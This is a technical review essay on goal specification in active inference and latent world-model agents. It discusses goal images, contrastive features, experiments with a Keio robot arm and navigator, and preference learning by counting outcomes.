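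The first term favours states that match the goal image. The second penalises states that match everything, and the third keeps the agent's actions varied. Mazzaglia and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the imagined states follow the learned dynamics exactly. Without that assumption, the agent could lower its score by imagining more convenient dynamics. The formula has no separate term for epistemic value, though Mazzaglia and colleagues compare the second term's effect to reducing ambiguity.

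If $f$ were perfect, the first two terms would together equal $-\log\,[\,p(\tilde{o}\mid s)/p(\tilde{o})\,]$, which by Bayes' rule is $-\log\,[\,p(s\mid\tilde{o})/p(s)\,]$. The agent therefore looks for states that become more probable given the goal image.

Formally, $P^*$ is still a distribution over pixels. The researchers defined it as a Laplace distribution centred on a 64 by 64 colour image, and got similar results with a unit-variance Gaussian. But the agent uses the goal image only through the vector $h(\tilde{o})$, so two photographs with the same vector set the same goal, however different they look to a person. Which other images count as close to the designer's chosen photograph depends on training.

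An action network proposes actions, so the agent does not search through plans at each step. A second network estimates the long-run value of $G_{\mathrm{NCE}}$. Both train on trajectories that the world model generates.

### Two sources of goals, two kinds of model

The experiments compare four agents with similar architectures and the same training routine. Two of them, Dreamer and Contrastive Dreamer, learn from the environment's reward. Dreamer is a well-known reinforcement learning agent with a decoder, and Contrastive Dreamer is a version without one. The other two, Likelihood-AIF and Contrastive-AIF, are given a goal image and receive no reward during training. Likelihood-AIF has a decoder and compares pixels, while Contrastive-AIF is the new method. This design separates the effect of the goal's source from the effect of the decoder.

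The first task is MiniGrid, in which the agent crosses an empty grid to reach a green square in a corner. The agent sees only part of the grid, and the goal image shows what it sees from the green square. The second is Reacher, in which a simulated two-link arm must put its tip inside a sphere. The sphere normally moves between episodes, but the researchers fixed its position so that one image could define the goal. A harder version, Distracting Reacher, changes the camera angle and colours and plays one of four videos in the background. The researchers kept the original plain blue background in the goal image for this version, so the image never matched the scene.

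| Task | Dreamer | Contrastive Dreamer | Likelihood-AIF | Contrastive-AIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, 6 by 6 | Learned quickly | Learned quickly | Average reward mostly below 0.4 out of 1 | Comparable to the reward-based agents |
| MiniGrid, 8 by 8 | Learned quickly | Learned quickly | Average reward mostly below 0.4 out of 1 | Reached the goal about twice as consistently as Likelihood-AIF, approaching the reward-based agents |
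| Reacher, easy and hard | Succeeded, more slowly | Succeeded | Failed in every run | Fastest to reach stable high rewards |
| Distracting Reacher | Failed | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |

The pixel problem from the worked example also occurs in Reacher. Most of each image is background, and the arm covers few pixels. When the researchers rescaled the pixel-based scores so that the best was 1.00, a pose very different from the goal still scored 0.98, so the scores gave Likelihood-AIF almost no guidance toward the goal. The contrastive scores fell more clearly as the arm moved away from the goal.

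Dreamer failed on Distracting Reacher despite having a reward function, because its decoder reproduced details of the background videos and missed the pose of the arm. Contrastive-AIF reached the sphere even though its goal image had the wrong background. Mazzaglia and colleagues conclude that contrastive objectives can be invariant to the background when the task's dynamics stay the same.

This is good evidence that learned features can repair the failure in the worked example, but the fixed sphere made the test easier. One target position for the tip solved every episode, so features that captured only the arm's pose would have been enough. The experiment could not show whether the same features would also keep the position of a small object that the arm has to move.

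The method's score function also needs 13.8 times fewer arithmetic operations and 3.5 times fewer parameters than the decoder. Training took 0.84 times as long as Dreamer's, while Likelihood-AIF's took 3.24 times as long as Dreamer's because it also had to generate images while learning how to act.

### What learned features may ignore

The researchers also mapped the scores across the 8 by 8 grid. Contrastive-AIF gave high scores to all four corners, with the steepest rise around the green one. They take this as a sign that the features are meaningful, since a corner resembles the goal more than the middle of the grid does. Mazzaglia and colleagues recognise that an agent that has never experienced the desired outcome would converge on the semantically closest state it knows, which here might be the wrong corner. They recommend better exploration, which would help an agent that has not found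 the goal, but not one whose features cannot distinguish the goal from something else.

Research on image recognition suggests that this second case is common. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) describes experiments that overlaid handwritten digits on photographs, so that the network could match images by the digit or by the photographed object. The two kinds of feature compete, and one can suppress the other. In similar tests, *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) found that contrastive learning concentrated on the background object and ignored the digit. Removing the background does not solve the problem, because another task may depend on the background.

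The designer can partly control which features the encoder learns by choosing the training pairs. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows that different pairs lead the network to learn different features, but improving one feature often makes another worse. For an active inference agent, the choice of negative examples therefore limits which goals a photograph can express. For example, if every cup in the training data was white, colour never helped to tell two images apart, so the encoder could fail to represent a cup's colour, and the contrastive loss would not reveal this.

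### Distance in newer world models

Many world models from 2026 also have no decoder, and their planners search for actions whose predicted latent state is close to the encoded goal image. Their developers don't usually call them active inference agents, and the planners discussed here have no epistemic term. But if the spread of the predictions is ignored, minimising the squared distance to the encoded goal is the same as maximising extrinsic value under a Gaussian target centred on that goal. Experiments with these planners therefore directly test this kind of target.

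*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost et al., 2026) examines whether images that are far apart in latent space are also far apart in the variables that matter for the task. LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns its own encoder by predicting the next latent state. Its rank correlation between the two distances was only 0.13 in Push-T, where a disc has to push a T-shaped block into position, and 0.00 in a task with a robot arm and a cube. DINO-WM, which uses an encoder pretrained on a large collection of images, reached 0.70 and 0.46 on the same tasks.

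LeWM's encoder had retained the information, since a simple decoder could recover most of the task variables accurately, but these variables hardly affected the distance. On average, each independent direction in the latent space contributes twice its variance to the squared distance between two images, a quantity that Hu and colleagues call metric leverage. If the block's position varies along a direction with variance 0.01 and the pusher's along one with variance 1, the pusher contributes a hundred times as much. A planner that uses plain distance cannot scale up the weak signal as a decoder can.

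Their remedy, SCALE, adds a training term that makes latent distances correlate with distances between the task variables. With one of the planners they tested, this raised success by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points, depending on the task. A control that only made the variables easier to decode helped less consistently. But someone has to choose the variables and read them from the simulator during training, so the encoder's training now depends on the hand-written specification that the goal image was supposed to replace. *SWIM* (2026) points out that irrelevant or redundant variables can also influence the resulting distances.

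Sometimes the latent states lack the necessary information. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pushing benchmark with several small objects. A version of LeWM that solved 98% of Push-T trials succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials on the new benchmark. Neither the pusher nor the objects could be recovered from its latent states. Random actions changed only 0.37% of the image per step, compared with 0.64% in Push-T, and the prediction loss changed little when the encoder ignored everything that moved.

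Strohm and colleagues fixed much of this with an extra loss that made the encoder keep enough information to infer which action had occurred between two images. Average success rose to 35%. Most of the successes came from trials in which the pusher only had to move itself to a zone. Success was 99% on those trials, 16% on the harder pushing trials and zero on the hardest. Inferring the action mainly requires knowing where the pusher is, so the loss does not guarantee that the encoder will keep everything the designer cares about.

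Background distractions are still a problem. According to *CF-JEPA* (2026), LeWM fails at even the smallest number of visual distractors, because nothing in its objective stops irrelevant signals from taking over the latent state. CF-JEPA separates features that the agent can control from those it cannot, and its latent states did not collapse in any configuration tested. This separation is a sensible way to decide what to ignore, since a goal about something the agent cannot influence is useless, but it doesn't rank the things the agent can influence.

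That ranking matters most when the goal image includes the robot. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared two errors in nine simulated tasks with a robot arm. One left the object just far enough from its target to count as a failure, and the other moved only the robot's hand by 5 cm. The hand error drew a penalty 6.3 to 35 times as large as the object error in raw pixels, and roughly 2 to 14 times as large in three kinds of pretrained features. An agent with such a target would favor matching the arm's pose in the image over finishing the task.

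To rule out bad predictions as the cause, they let the planner use an exact copy of the simulator. The planner solved none of 72 episodes in which it had to move an object. With a newly trained score that measured progress towards the object and then towards the goal, it averaged 68% success under the same conditions, but success fell to nearly zero when it had to use learned dynamics. Learned features had reduced the bias found in pixels but had not removed it.

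A designer cannot check any of this by looking at the goal image. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) describes an attack that makes imperceptible changes to a goal image so that LeWM's encoder gives it the features of a different scene, misdirecting the planner toward another goal.

### What a single image leaves unspecified

Even with a perfect encoder, a goal image does not show which of its contents the designer cares about. A photo meant to specify a cup in a bin also shows the robot's arm, the lighting, and a newspaper on the floor. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) proposes that a goal representation should contain enough information for reaching the goal optimally and discard everything else. This would remove the lighting but probably keep the newspaper, because the robot could move it.

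One remedy is to mark the relevant part of the goal image. *Attacca* (2026) describes an agent that receives a goal image, a mask showing which object is the target, and the type of interaction wanted. In the Gaussian target, a mask amounts to giving the unmarked pixels a very large variance. Marking only the 25 pixels where the object belongs fixes the worked example, since the misplaced object now incurs a penalty of 25 and the brighter background incurs none. But anything white that covers those 25 pixels also gets a perfect score, including a white gripper held in front of the camera.

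Many different scenes can also count as success. The cup may lie on its side, or the arm may have moved away. *Wish you were here* (2021) reports experiments in which a robotic hand had to plug in a 3.5 mm jack. Training with a growing collection of successful end states worked better and faster than training with a single goal state or with only the end states of the demonstrations. The equivalent for $P^*$ is a mixture with one component per image, which gives a high score to any observation close to at least one of the images. The designer then needs many photos, and has to hope that they vary in the irrelevant details and agree on the relevant ones.

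The MiniGrid goal image shows what the agent would see at the goal, so someone had to place the agent there first to capture the image. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) recommends instead that goal images reflect the camera of whoever sets the task and show one object unambiguously. A person could then use a phone photo of a particular armchair, but the agent would have to recognise the chair from other angles, and comparing whole images would be nearly useless.

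A goal image also does not show which details must stay as they are and which do not matter. The pixel-based target penalises every visible change, including a shadow, while features that ignore the background would let the robot knock over a plant there. Which is right depends on whether the designer cares about the plant. *Rearrangement* (2020), a proposal for testing household robots, notes that a goal image does not constrain objects outside the frame and may fail to show that one object should be inside another. It suggests, among other things, showing the agent examples of scenes that are not the goal, so that it can learn which attributes are important.

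Generated goal images make the problem worse. Photographing the finished task requires doing the task first, so some researchers use image-editing models to generate an image of the result from a written instruction. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) found that leading commercial editors produced more photorealistic images than its own method but often missed the target object or altered unrelated content. An agent that tries to match such an image exactly will treat the editor's mistakes as part of its goal.

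Finally, a goal image doesn't show the route to the goal, and closeness to the goal is often a poor measure of progress. For example, a robot may have to move its hand away from the final pose to grasp something. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead. They gave it a perfect simulator and the true distances of the hand and objects from their targets, so its failures could not come from bad predictions or features. Its success rate fell from 92% when the target was five steps away to 41% when it was twenty steps away.

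Intermediate targets help a great deal. Sakib and colleagues replaced the final goal image with the frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration and changed nothing else. The planner then solved 65 of the 72 episodes, up from none, because copying the arm's recorded movements also moved the object. On the benchmark by Strohm and colleagues, images of the intermediate stages raised success from 27% to 62% on medium pushing trials and from 16% to 55% on hard ones. Torresan and colleagues tested the same kind of goal shaping in a grid, using cells instead of images as targets.

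Sakib and colleagues also obtain intermediate targets without a demonstration of the task. Their planner links frames from the world model's training data into a graph, finds the shortest path to the goal image, and aims at a frame a few moves ahead. In a simulated maze with goals 200 steps away, the success rate rose from 12% to 85%. In Push-T, the path had to follow recorded pushes for as long as possible, since jumping between recordings could require the block to move without anything pushing it. The planner can find a feasible route wherever the data contain one, but that route repeats what happened in the recordings. If the block was dragged across something fragile in them, the intermediate images would lead the agent to do the same.

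## Goal images on physical robots

In late 2025, a laboratory at Keio University described two robots that get their goals from single images and their actions from recordings of people operating them. In the workshop slides *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems*, Murata (2026) sets out the design they share. A generative policy proposes action sequences, a world model predicts where each would lead, and the program estimates expected free energy from sampled predictions. He argues that robots trained only to imitate haven't learned how to explore and keep repeating the same action.

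### An arm with 64 manoeuvres

In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference With a Temporally Hierarchical World Model*, Fujii and Murata (2025) used their controller on a robot arm, apparently a low-cost open-source model. The arm faces a dish, a pot with a lid, a pan, and one or two coloured balls. A person collected training data by moving a leader arm, which the robot copied. Each recording lasts 100 time steps at five per second, enough for two manoeuvres such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan. The eight kinds of manoeuvre give 36 valid combinations for scenes with one ball and 72 for scenes with two. The robot observes camera images of 64 by 80 pixels, and its actions are joint angles.

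The world model has a slow and a fast latent state. Fujii and Murata meant the slow state to track the overall progress of the task, such as where the balls and the lid are, and the fast state to hold momentary detail. The slow state changes more gradually because its time constant is 32, compared with 4 for the fast state.

Another network, the action model, compresses 50 steps of joint angles into an "abstract action". Each abstract action is the sum of two vectors, one from each of two learned lists of eight, so there are 64 possible abstract actions. The network can also turn any of them back into joint angles. The abstract world model takes the current slow state and an abstract action, and directly predicts the slow state that the whole manoeuvre would produce. Evaluating all the candidates this way takes 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds for predicting step by step.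 It also avoids the problem from the previous section that closeness to the goal image is a poor measure of progress, because the program scores the outcome of a whole manoeuvre rather than a half-finished grasp.

The score is the usual expected free energy, with a preference distribution $P^*(o \mid o_{\text{pref}})$ conditioned on the goal image $o_{\text{pref}}$. Since $P^*$ is a distribution over camera images, the agent compares the predicted image with the goal image. A precision $\gamma$, the inverse of a variance, sets how fast the probability falls as the difference between the two images grows. Murata's slides show that the laboratory's 2024 arm controller had used a contrastive objective, so the newer arm went back to generating predicted images.

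Fujii and Murata ran 140 trials with balls and 24 with the lid. The object had to reach its goal position within 50 steps (ten seconds).

| Controller | Red ball | Blue ball | Opening lid | Closing lid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| Diffusion policy with goal image | 18.6% | 25.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 24.4% |
| Single-level world model | 41.4% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
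| No abstract world model | 40.0% | 21.4% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 37.2% |

(The single-level model's total looks slightly too high, since its four scores imply 49.4%.) A diffusion policy generates actions by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by camera images. The one in the table also received the goal image, but it did not predict where its actions would lead, and it often failed to grasp or place objects.

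The last row, the most informative, shows a version that decoded its candidates from the same action model but predicted their outcomes step by step. It succeeded about half as often as the full system, so a good goal image was of limited use when the system mispredicted the outcomes of its actions.

Most of the full system's failures also came from wrong predictions. The robot would choose a manoeuvre that grasped nothing because the model predicted the ball would reach its goal anyway. In a scene with only a blue ball, the model predicted red balls on both the dish and the pan after a manoeuvre that normally takes a ball out of the pot. Nobody had demonstrated that manoeuvre with an empty pot, and Fujii and Murata suspect the model learned false dependencies for combinations missing from the data.

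Fujii and Murata also tested the system on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, where its average success rate was 37.5%, against 34.8% for the diffusion policy. It succeeded in 93.8% of drawer trials but in none of the light bulb trials, where the diffusion policy succeeded 52.6% of the time. The pixel comparison might explain this difference, since moving a drawer presumably changes far more of the image than switching a bulb does. They did not test that explanation, and the 64 abstract actions may instead have lacked a good movement for the switch.

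### Curiosity about the pot

The test of whether the arm would explore began with the blue ball in the pan and the lid closed, so the robot could not know whether the pot held a red ball. The test compared only two abstract actions: moving the blue ball to the dish, which served the goal, and opening the lid, which would reveal the inside of the pot. The action with the lower score is preferred.

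| Precision $\gamma$ | Moving the ball | Opening the lid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 |
| 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 |

The robot moved the ball at the high precision and opened the lid at the low one. Fujii and Murata correctly conclude that adjusting the precision can induce exploration, but the adjustment has to be very large. If the goal term is proportional to $\gamma$, as for a Gaussian, these scores imply that opening the lid has about 1.5 nats more epistemic value and that the two actions score equally when $\gamma$ is about 0.0015. At $\gamma = 100$, the difference in the goal term is more than 60,000 times the difference in epistemic value. Each of the thousands of pixels in an image can add to the goal term, but there are far fewer things to find out about a pot.

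The epistemic term counts only information about the fast state, because the derivation gives the slow state the same distribution before and after the imagined observation, so it cancels. But the slow state was supposed to represent where the balls are. The scores imply epistemic values of roughly 4.7 nats for moving the ball and 6.3 nats for opening the lid. The answer to a yes-or-no question such as "is there a red ball in the pot?" provides at most 0.69 nats, so the term must mostly measure something else.

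Fujii and Murata acknowledge that they tuned the precision by hand and did not test whether exploring helps the robot complete a task. Exploring could hardly have helped in this scene, because the goal-directed move involved only the blue ball.

### A photograph as a destination

The navigation robot, from October 2025, is a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a wide-angle camera on top. Its goal image shows the view from a spot in the room, and the robot has to drive to that spot. The room measures 4.7 by 6.3 metres, with black desk chairs along three walls, a meeting table in the middle and four stools as landmarks. The chairs look so alike that the robot often cannot determine its position when it faces a wall. The navigation team drove the robot by remote control for 30,000 time steps, about 100 minutes, and trained the policy and the world model on the recordings.

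A diffusion policy generates the candidates. It receives camera images but not the goal image, and turns eight samples of random noise into eight sequences of 64 velocity commands. On a clear path, the candidates go straight or curve to either side, and in front of a chair most of them turn. The robot carries out the first 32 commands of the best candidate, and then the policy generates eight new candidates.

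To rank the candidates, a world model with a slow and a fast level imagines the images that the camera would record along each one. Murata's slides report that its long predictions resemble the real video more than those of a single-level model, with a structural similarity of 0.458 against 0.371 (1 would be a perfect match). For each future time step, the program draws 25 samples and averages

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s \mid \hat{o})\,\|\,p(s)\big] \; + \; \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f(\hat{o}),\, f(o_g)\big)$$

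where $\hat{o}$ is an imagined image, $o_g$ the goal image and $f$ an encoder. The first term is the epistemic value with its sign reversed, computed only for the fast level. The second is the mean squared distance between the two images' features. (One version of the published formula also has a minus sign on the second term. Taken literally, that would reward the robot for staying away from its goal, so it is presumably a misprint.)

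The encoder $f$ makes the goal term quite different from the arm's. The team trained it so that the distance between two images' features reflects the physical distance between the places where the camera recorded them, as estimated from the robot's movements. The robot therefore compares its predictions with the goal more by location than by appearance. This avoids the weakness of pixel distance described in the previous section, but it also means that a goal image can only specify where the robot should go. For example, a photograph of a pulled-out chair can be used to send the robot to the chair, but not to make a robot with an arm pull the chair out.

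The weight $1/\sigma^2$ follows a fixed schedule. It starts near 0.09, reaches 1.54 after ten decisions (about a minute at the recording rate), and levels off at 3, so the robot explores first and heads for the goal later. Because the schedule depends on elapsed time and not on the robot's uncertainty, the robot gets the exploratory weighting at the start even if it can see its goal, and almost the full goal weighting after two minutes even when it is lost. The team concedes that the schedule is a heuristic and that balancing exploration and goal-seeking automatically remains an open problem.

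The robot ran 36 trials, with six starting poses, three goals per pose and two runs per goal. In half of them, it had to explore before it could determine its location. A trial succeeded if the robot entered a predefined area around the goal within 1,000 time steps.

| System | All trials | Exploration needed | Not needed | Collisions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75% | 78% | 72% | 0.81 |
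| Single-level world model | 64% | 61% | 67% | 0.81 |
| Goal term only | 53% | 28% | 78% | 1.00 |
| FlowNav | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.31 |
| NoMaD | 8% | 6% | 11% | 2.86 |
| Gaussian proposals | 36% | 44% | 28% | 0.94 |
| Cross-entropy method (9 trials) | – | – | 0% | 3.78 |

In the trials that needed exploration, adding epistemic value raised the number of successes from 5 to 14 out of 18. Without it, the robot mostly stayed where it was, facing a row of chairs. In the other 18 trials, the version with only the goal term succeeded 14 times and the version with epistemic value 13 times. In the image-sorting experiments, information terms never increased the reward, perhaps because the sorting agent could always see the shape it had to move.

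The comparison with FlowNav and NoMaD is less informative because both are pretrained navigation policies that the team applied directly to this room, whereas the full system's world model was trained on 100 minutes of driving there.

### What the recordings contribute

The last two rows of the table suggest that the robot learned to avoid the furniture mostly from the recordings. Neither the goal image nor the formula includes this requirement. When the team replaced the diffusion policy with simple Gaussian sampling, success fell from 75% to 36%. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples action sequences and shifts its sampling towards the best ones, searched harder for a low expected free energy. With this method, the robot failed in all nine trials and hit something almost four times per trial, even though it started from positions that needed no exploration.

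The team takes this as evidence for combining a learned action prior with expected free energy. Another possible explanation is that the world model's predictions are worthless for the unusual action sequences that a harder search finds, because the model learned from a person's ordinary driving. The search would then pick sequences whose prediction errors make them look successful. Nine trials are too few to distinguish this explanation from a badly tuned search. Either way, the score worked well only when another component had already ruled out most of the bad actions.

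The diffusion policy serves as the prior over policies, a standard component of active inference. In small discrete agents, as Murata's slides show, an array labelled E holds this prior and a separate array holds the preferences. The goal image therefore specifies only part of what the agent has been set to do.

How far can the goal image move the robot away from its habits? Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied the same selection step in language models, where a program draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. They proved that the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and the original one is at most

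$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

and they cite later work that extends the bound to diffusion models. For the navigator's eight candidates it comes to 1.2 nats per decision. A cruder bound is easier to picture: choosing the best of eight can make an action at most eight times as probable as it was under the policy alone. If the operator seldom reversed out of corners, and the policy proposes reversing once in a thousand samples, the robot will reverse in at most 0.8% of its decisions, however strongly the goal image favours it.

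The arm is more restricted, because it can only reach goals that one of its 64 abstract actions achieves in a single manoeuvre. Fujii and Murata say their immediate next step is tasks that need several manoeuvres in a row.

Diffusion policies may repeat their training data almost exactly. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one to grasp a cup using 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They then tested it with the cup between the trained positions, with the cup outside the fixed camera's view, and with distractors that included pictures of a cat and a dog. In every kind of test, the policy almost exactly reproduced a training sequence, even when that sequence was useless for the scene in front of it. He and colleagues consider this memorisation an advantage when data are scarce. A simple lookup table they built to do the same thing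 performed about as well.

Their result may not apply fully to the navigator, because its recordings contain many continuations from similar views and its candidates did vary. But 15 drives is still a small dataset, and the team reports behaviour consistent with the result. After an unfavourable movement, the policy sometimes proposed actions typical of the training data even though the robot needed to recover.

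This provides some safety, because a badly chosen goal image is unlikely to make the arm perform a movement that nobody demonstrated. It can still make the arm perform a demonstrated movement in the wrong scene, such as placing a ball that it never picked up. The arm can also learn operator habits from the data that have nothing to do with the goal, such as always passing the table on the same side.

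### Goals that nobody tried

Neither study reports a trial with an unreachable or misleading goal image. The navigation team took its goal images from nine designated views of the room. In a later version of the paper, the team randomised starts and goals within the same room, and success fell only slightly, to 69%. With obstacles absent from the training data, success fell to 6 of 16 trials and collisions nearly doubled. The team traced most failures to prediction errors near similar-looking or very close objects. It also found that the encoder $f$ sometimes gave a wrong estimate of how near the goal was, particularly with difficult goal images.

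Both robots carry out the candidate with the lowest score, however bad that score is, and neither study describes a threshold at which the robot would refuse. If the arm were given a picture of a red ball in the pan when the scene held only a blue one, a world model that has already predicted red balls where there were none could well predict success, and the arm would make the movements with an empty gripper. The lookup table of He and colleagues provides a partial safeguard by flagging the current image when it is too far from all the training images. The same check on a goal image would probably catch a photograph of a different room, but it could miss a picture of the right room with one object wrong.

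The navigation study also lacks a simpler control. The team removed the epistemic term but never the goal term, so we don't know how often the robot would have entered the goal area by exploring alone. The robot had 1,000 time steps, or more than three minutes, to get there in a room of about 30 square metres. Running the same 36 trials without the goal term would show how much of the 75% success rate is due to the photograph.

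## Preferences accumulated from the agent's own experience

In preference learning without a teacher, the agent starts with no preferences, counts the states or outcomes it encounters, and treats the frequent ones as its target, so nobody chooses the target for it. The Keio University robots, by contrast, got their goals from photographs, so a person still decided where each robot should go. Mazzaglia and colleagues' survey lists learning without a teacher alongside learning from expert demonstrations, which the next section covers.

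In *Active inference: demystified and compared*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) recommend having the agent learn preferences from its own experience when preferences change over time or the designer lacks knowledge of the domain. They illustrate the difficulty of specifying rewards with a thermostat, asking whether its controller should be rewarded only for turning on the heating in winter.

### The counting rule

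Suppose an outcome can take $K$ values, and the target gives them probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, so it holds a distribution over them. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number $c_i$ for each outcome:

$$p(p_1,\dots,p_K) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i^{\,c_i-1}$$

Outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, so by Bayes' rule, observing it multiplies this density by $p_i$. That raises one exponent by 1 and leaves the rest alone. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with $c_i + 1$ in place of $c_i$. Statisticians call a prior "conjugate" when updating it gives a distribution of the same family. The agent's average target is then

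$$P^*(o=i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Each $c_i$ is a count plus the initial value the designer chose. If the agent counts hidden states, it adds the probability it assigns to each state instead of 1, so a state it considers 70% likely gets 0.7.

This is a standard statistical method for estimating how often something happens, but using the estimate as a goal is unusual. Although confusing the target with a prediction is a mistake (see the first section), preference learning deliberately uses a record of the past as the target.

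### Two identical rooms

Suppose that in every episode an agent enters either a left room or a right room. It knows where both doors lead, so neither choice has any epistemic value. Both counts start at 1, and each visit adds 1. Active inference agents usually choose a policy with probability proportional to $e^{-G}$, up to a temperature, which is 1 here. Each time step in a room adds $-\log P^*$ of that room to $G$. An agent that stays for $T$ steps therefore chooses the left room with probability

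$$\frac{c_L^{\,T}}{c_L^{\,T}+c_R^{\,T}}$$

The table follows an agent that happens to go left every time.

| Visits so far, all to the left | Counts (left, right) | Chance of left next, 1 step per visit | Chance of left next, 4 steps per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2, 1 | 67% | 94.1% |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 75% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 4, 1 | 80% | 99.6% |

With one step per visit, this is Pólya's urn, a classic problem in probability. The share of visits to the left room eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Even in identical buildings, such agents would each end up with different preferences.

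A coin flip determines which room the agent enters first. With four steps per visit, the agent then has about a 92% chance of never entering the other room. The rooms are identical, so the resulting preference carries no information about them.

In the two rooms, letting old counts fade reinforces an early accident instead of undoing it. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026) describes a fading rule that amounts to multiplying every count by $\eta/(\eta+1)$ after each full update, where $\eta$ sets the length of the memory. The agent keeps adding to the count for the room it visits, while the count for the other room, which it should reconsider, shrinks towards zero, halving about every 14 episodes if $\eta = 20$.

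### Holes and Frisbees

Sajid and colleagues tested preference learning in FrozenLake, an environment from OpenAI's Gym. Their version is a three-by-three grid of ice with a Frisbee in one cell and a hole in another, each three moves from the start. The agent observes its position and a score, which is positive at the Frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere. It cannot leave the Frisbee or hole cell after entering it, and an episode lasts at most 15 steps.

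Two agents without preference learning serve as baselines. The researchers wrote the first agent's target by hand, with a log preference of 4 nats for a positive score and −4 for a negative one. With the Frisbee in a fixed place, it averaged 99.88 points out of 100 over 200 runs of 500 episodes. The second agent had no preferences and averaged 50.03, because it went to the hole as often as to the Frisbee. That is reasonable for a purely curious agent, since finding either one reveals where the other is.

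The researchers then made parts of the agent learnable, starting with the likelihood, the table that links states to observations. They gave each entry a starting count of 5. In 15 runs without preferences, the agents explored efficiently, covering new ground without revisiting old cells, and kept finding new routes in later episodes.

Next, Sajid and colleagues held the likelihood fixed and let the agents learn preferences over the score, with a starting count of 1 for each of its three values. They kept separate counts for each time step and ran the simulation ten times for each of two outcomes. In the first, the agent met the hole first and stayed there, observing a negative score. It learned to prefer a negative score at the fourth time step, when a direct route reaches the hole. They describe this agent as concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In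 the second, the agent met the Frisbee first and likewise learned to prefer its score.

A few falls are enough to make the agent prefer the hole. If each episode adds one count, then after five falls the negative score has a count of 6 at the fourth step, and the other two scores still have 1. The agent gives the hole a probability of 75% and prefers it to the Frisbee by $\ln 6$, or about 1.8 nats, at that step and every later one.

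Finally, the agents learned the likelihood and the preferences together, again in ten runs. Every cell now had some novelty, which made the agents explore, but their preference for the hole outweighed it, and after five episodes they went straight there. This is not fully consistent with a later paragraph about the same figure, which describes the agent as preferring the goal from the fourth step. The paper doesn't report how often an agent that learns its own preferences comes to prefer the hole. Judging by the agent without preferences, it should be about half the time.

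The designers still chose what the agents counted, which was scores. If the hole and the Frisbee swapped places and the agent knew it, a hole-seeker that had counted scores would go to the hole's new cell. An agent that had counted positions would return to the hole's old cell and find the Frisbee, even if both agents had had the same experience before the swap.

### Pepper

In 2021, Sajid, Tigas and several colleagues applied the idea to a deep agent called Pepper. It plans like the deep agents in earlier sections, but its target comes from conjugate priors that it updates with experience. It can learn preferences over states or outcomes across time, without a reward signal.

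An agent can learn preferences by counting its observations only if those observations repeat. A camera almost never records the same image twice, so nearly every image would have a count of one. An agent with high-dimensional observations therefore has to count something more compressed, and the obvious candidate is the latent state. The encoder then determines which experiences are treated as the same. If it maps a hole and a dark patch of ice to similar latent states, time spent on one adds to the preference for the other.

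A continuous latent vector has no categories to count. The Gaussian distribution also has conjugate priors, which let the agent track a mean and a spread instead. This summary is compact but can be misleading. For example, an agent that spent half its time at each end of a corridor would get a target centred on the middle, where it might never have stopped.

The team tested Pepper in FrozenLake and in a small three-dimensional world, each with and without volatility (changes in the environment). They compared how confident the agent's preferences became and how much it kept exploring. The agents learned precise preferences and acted to satisfy them when the environment was constant, but their preferences stayed uncertain and they kept exploring when it was volatile. Sajid, Tigas and Friston (2022), in *Active inference, preference learning and adaptive behaviour*, report the same pattern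 in FrozenLake with the agent's model of the environment held fixed, so the difference did not come from learning a better model.

The counting rule explains why this happens. Over 20 episodes, an agent that counts scores at one particular time step might meet the hole every time in one lake, but meet the hole and the Frisbee ten times each in a lake that changes.

| Lake | Counts (hole, Frisbee, neutral) | Target | Preference for hole over Frisbee |
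|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 21, 1, 1 | 91%, 4%, 4% | 3.0 nats |
| Volatile | 11, 11, 1 | 48%, 48%, 4% | 0 nats |

In the constant lake, an alternative route would need to provide about 3 nats of information per step to compete with the hole. In the volatile lake, the two destinations have equal extrinsic value, so even a small amount of epistemic value decides where the agent goes. The balance between exploring and settling down therefore adjusts without the hand-written schedule that the navigation robot in the previous section needed.

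"Uncertain" doesn't quite describe the second agent, though. Both agents have made 20 observations, and their counts add up to the same total. The volatile agent has learned to like two things equally, and its preferences are about as firm as the other agent's, so more episodes of the same kind would not make it favor one of the two.

That is fine for some purposes, and an agent that keeps exploring a changing environment will at least notice the changes. But an environment's volatility has no particular connection to whether a task is finished. A tidying robot built this way would settle into a routine in an empty house and keep wandering in a busy one, roughly the opposite of what its owner needs.

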